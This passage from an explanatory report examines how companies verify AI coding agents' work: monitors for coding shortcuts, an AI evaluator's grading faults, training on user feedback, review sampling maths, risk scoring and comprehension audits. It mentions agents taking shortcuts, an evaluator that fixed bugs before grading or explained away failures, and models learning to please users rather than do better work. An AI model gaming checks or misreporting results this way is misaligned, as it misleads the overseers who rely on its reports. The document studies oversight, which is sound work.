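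The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as specified. Developers can still prove that a particular program meets its specification.

The team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves. For example, its monitor for coding shortcuts used a list of suspicious patterns that grew during training.

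For larger jobs, in which an agent writes a whole project from a description, the team built an AI evaluator that turns the description into a checklist and examines the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a project that didn't work as a whole. Sometimes they fixed the agent's bugs before grading, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explained away failures.

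The team revised the evaluator's instructions to address these faults and measured how often it picked the best of up to four programs, as judged by each original project's tests. That share rose from 57.9 percent with the first revision to 67.4 percent with the fourth. A fifth revision, with longer lists of rules and prohibited commands, lowered it to 59.6 percent. The benchmark has only 104 tasks, so chance may account for part of these differences. The average loss from picking the wrong program barely changed between the first and fourth revisions, even though the evaluator made fewer mistakes, so the remaining mistakes were worse on average.

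Updating a verifier takes continual work, and the verifier always lags behind because someone has to notice a new shortcut before adding a check for it. Updates also make progress harder to measure, since a score from this month's verifier may not be comparable to one from last month's.

### Users as the verifier

Users can compare a program with wishes they never wrote down, so their reactions can expose errors in the specification as well as in the program. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers used a coding assistant. An AI judge labeled each reply the engineers sent after their opening request by what it implied about the assistant's previous response. Of these replies, 3.5 percent were positive, 20.0 percent negative and 76.6 percent neutral.

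The researchers then compared ways of training on these sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning imitated every response. The most successful method made responses that drew approval more likely and those that drew complaints less likely:

| Benchmark | Imitating every response | Using the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench, an internal benchmark | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench, which tests instruction following | 62.3% | 67.4% |

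Ignoring the responses that drew complaints lowered the model's average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, apparently because those responses still contained a lot of useful work.

These results show that a model can learn from user feedback. But the team measured success mostly with benchmarks and did not test whether new users were happier with the work, so the results are only indirect evidence that feedback brings a model closer to what users want.

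User approval is itself a proxy. Under the Qwen Team's scheme, a user who accepts a result and moves on to a new request may count as implicitly approving it. An engineer who accepted the key-checking program and asked for the next feature could count as approving it, even if the first double charge might come weeks later. Users can also complain about correct work, so the AI judge separately records whether a complaint seems fair. The training signal is therefore the AI judge's interpretation of the user's impression of the work.

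The team avoided training a separate reward model on the feedback because they expected a stronger model to exploit it. Learning directly from users leaves no reward model to exploit, but the model can still learn to please users without doing better work. The team trained on a fixed set of past sessions, so the experiment did not show what would happen over many rounds of optimizing for approval.

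### How many changes to sample

When people can't read every change, they can read a random sample. Suppose a share p of changes is faulty and a reviewer notices a fault with probability d. The chance of finding at least one fault in n changes is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 2 percent of changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer has to read 149 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault. A reviewer who catches half of the faults has to read 299. The table gives the number of changes to read for the same 95 percent chance:

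| Share of changes that are faulty | Reviewer catches every fault | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 | 14,978 |

These numbers barely depend on how many changes the company makes, provided the total is much larger than the sample. A company that merges 300,000 changes a month needs to read about as many as one that merges 3,000, so sampling, unlike full review, can keep up as output grows.

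Sampling estimates how often the work goes wrong, but it stops few individual faults. If a company merges 3,000 changes a month and 60 are faulty, a perfect reviewer who reads 149 will find about three, and the other 57 will reach customers. Sampling at this rate would also do little to discourage shortcuts, because it covers only 5 percent of the work. In the earlier model of when a shortcut is worthwhile, reviewers who caught 60 percent of shortcuts had to read a third of the work to deter them.

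The calculation also requires d, which reviewers tend to overestimate if they never learn what they missed. A company can measure d by slipping known faults into the sample, as long as it removes them before release. For faults of intent, d depends on what the reviewer knows about the customer, so reading more carefully may not raise it.

Reviewers may also catch fewer problems as they get used to agents' work. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, rechecking changes when one person has approved many in a row, and showing reviewers how their approval rates compare with later defects. They did not test any of these measures. Rotation brings in reviewers who know less about the project, and it may only delay habituation, because the team still reviews the same number of agent changes.

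### Sending reviewers where the risk is

Reviewers can find more faults per hour if they know which changes are likely to be dangerous. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each change by its chance of causing a production incident. In the paper's example, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents.

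Suppose a score works equally well for all faults, and 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. The 100 flagged changes then contain 12 faults, and the other 900 contain 8. For a 95 percent chance of finding a fault, a perfect reviewer would need to read 24 flagged changes, 149 changes chosen from the whole set, or 336 unflagged changes.

A company that reads only flagged changes will never learn about those eight faults, or whether their number is growing, so it also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged changes. The score is another proxy. Meta trained its model to predict incidents, and a payment program could occasionally charge someone twice without engineers ever recording an incident.

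### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect when people approve work they do not understand. They designed the audits for leading AI laboratories, where agents do a growing share of the research. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes.

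The participants may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer without AI help. They must explain the design, how the code behaves, and why they made their main decisions, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The team can divide this knowledge among its members, as long as someone understands each important aspect. Short notice makes it harder to study for the audit.

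If the team fails, it has to pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until it can show it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend a unit's right to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors would choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

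Nobody has yet tried this proposal. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting setup. The pilot could measure the cost and whether auditors agree. If it found few problems, however, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too weak to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

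An audit checks that someone is able to compare a system with the human intent behind it, but doesn't directly make that comparison. A team could explain exactly why its payment service deletes keys after 24 hours and pass the audit, but still be wrong about how long customers' phones stay offline.

### Does every change need a human reviewer?

Some developers think most of this human effort is misplaced. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to review all of an agent's code creates a bottleneck and gives false assurance, because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests. He cites research at Microsoft which concluded that human review rarely found deep bugs even before agents. He would have separate agents review most changes and reserve people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law holds a named person responsible.

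The claim that people can't review everything is well supported. At Meta, lines per human-submitted change more than doubled in a year and changes per developer rose by 51 percent, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Whether every change needs human review is harder to settle. Meta's RADAR system combines fixed rules, the risk score, an AI reviewer and automated checks, and can merge a change with no human review. It has examined more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR excludes some automated tools that modify tests, so that people still oversee those changes.

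RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. If a risk score placed just 2 percent of future incidents in the safer half of all changes, that half would have about a fiftieth of the other half's incident rate even if review had no effect. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify changes that rarely cause incidents, but they don't show that the automated review is as good as a person's or measure how many changes missed the intent.

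Other companies have made similar choices. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company sorts pull requests by risk. It argues that most changes in a mature code base need only a check that they work, which AI can do well, and that requiring approval for every small style or documentation fix slows engineers down without making the code safer.

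Many practitioners partly agree. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 73.6 percent would accept an AI-written cleanup without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks, compared with 86.2 percent for a human-written one. Agarwal and colleagues found support in blog posts and online discussions for concentrating human attention on important changes. But those sources also describe careful review as the way a team comes to understand its code, a benefit that incident counts don't measure.

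Both sides accept that people should review some changes, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which ones. Authentication code is obviously sensitive, but a change that deletes old payment keys could look like routine cleanup. Monperrus also keeps human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. This exception could be very large, because intent includes what people never wrote down, and the builder and an AI reviewer may both fail to notice that something is missing.

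A company could test this by asking people who know its customers well to review a random sample of its low-risk changes, and giving them enough time to judge whether each change does what someone wanted. Suppose these reviewers catch half of the changes that miss the intent. If they reviewed 299 changes and found none that did, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of its low-risk changes miss the intent.
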